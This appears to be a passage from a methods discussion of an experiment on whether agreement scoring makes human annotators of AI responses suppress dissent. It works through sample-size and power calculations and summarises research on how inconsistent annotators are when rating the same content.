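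(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 900 judgements.

But judgements by the same person aren't independent, because some people dissent more than others. A within-person correlation of 0.05 means that personal dissent rates typically differ from the average by about 9 percentage points. If each person makes 50 judgements, the number needed rises by a factor of

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45,

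to about 3,100 judgements from some 62 people in each group.

Asking each person for more judgements does little to reduce the number of people needed. With 200 judgements each instead of 50, the requester would still need about 50 people per group. The correlation matters much more. If it were 0.2, each group would need about 195 people making 50 judgements each, so the requester should estimate the correlation from past work before deciding how many people to include.

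A baseline period can reduce the number of people needed. If everyone first makes 50 judgements under the same rules, the requester can compare how much each person changes, so lasting differences between people don't affect the comparison. Each group would then need about 37 people, provided their dissent rates would otherwise have stayed the same.

Without a baseline, 62 people per group are enough to compare two of the four groups, for example those with and without work at stake among annotators who know the rule. The requester needs more people to show that the explanation makes annotators respond more strongly to the stakes, because this requires comparing two differences. If dissent falls from 20 to 15 per cent only when annotators both know the rule and have work at stake, the requester needs about 130 people per group, or roughly 530 in total.

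The hidden checks with unpopular correct answers need fewer judgements because the effect being tested is larger. Eight per person, with about 60 people in each group, would be enough to detect a rise from 60 to 70 per cent in the share choosing the popular wrong answer.

The requester should choose one main measure in advance. Testing for all four signs separately, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, would raise the chance of at least one false alarm to as much as about one in five.

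### Annotators with no settled preference

Answers can also change because the annotator never had a settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, by comparing each person's ratings of identical or similar content. One annotator rated a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. For three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 16.7 per cent of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. An agreement score gives annotators no reason to contradict themselves in this way.

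Carelessness might explain some of the inconsistency. The researchers reply that the inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and type of content. Passing an easy check doesn't prove that someone read everything else carefully, but it makes carelessness a less complete explanation.

Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed 18.6 per cent of the majority verdicts on harm, but the new verdicts aren't necessarily better. The more consistent annotators tended to give higher harm ratings, and someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 will look consistent partly because their ratings have little room to vary. Removing inconsistent annotators may therefore also remove annotators who use the middle of the scale.

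This matters for the experiment because an annotator with no preference between two responses can easily choose the one they expect to be popular. The score would then reduce dissent without anyone suppressing a real judgement, and the requester would mostly lose noise. Losing the opinion of someone who firmly preferred the other response would be much more serious.

Repeating some comparisons can help separate the two. Before explaining any rule, the requester shows each annotator the same comparisons twice, at least a week apart, and notes where the annotator chose the minority response both times. It shows those comparisons again during the experiment. Some annotators will switch under any rule, since a person choosing by coin flip would pick the minority response twice in a row a quarter of the time, and would then switch half the time. But if 20 per cent switch when their scores have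 no consequences and 35 per cent switch when their scores decide their work, the difference suggests that some people gave up a view they had held.

With a dissent rate of 20 per cent, ten repeated comparisons would produce at most about two such cases per person, so detecting that difference would take at least 70 people in each group. Annotators may also remember their earlier answer and stick to it, which would hide some of the effect. Swapping the order of the two responses would make memory less useful and reveal anyone who had simply been choosing the first one.
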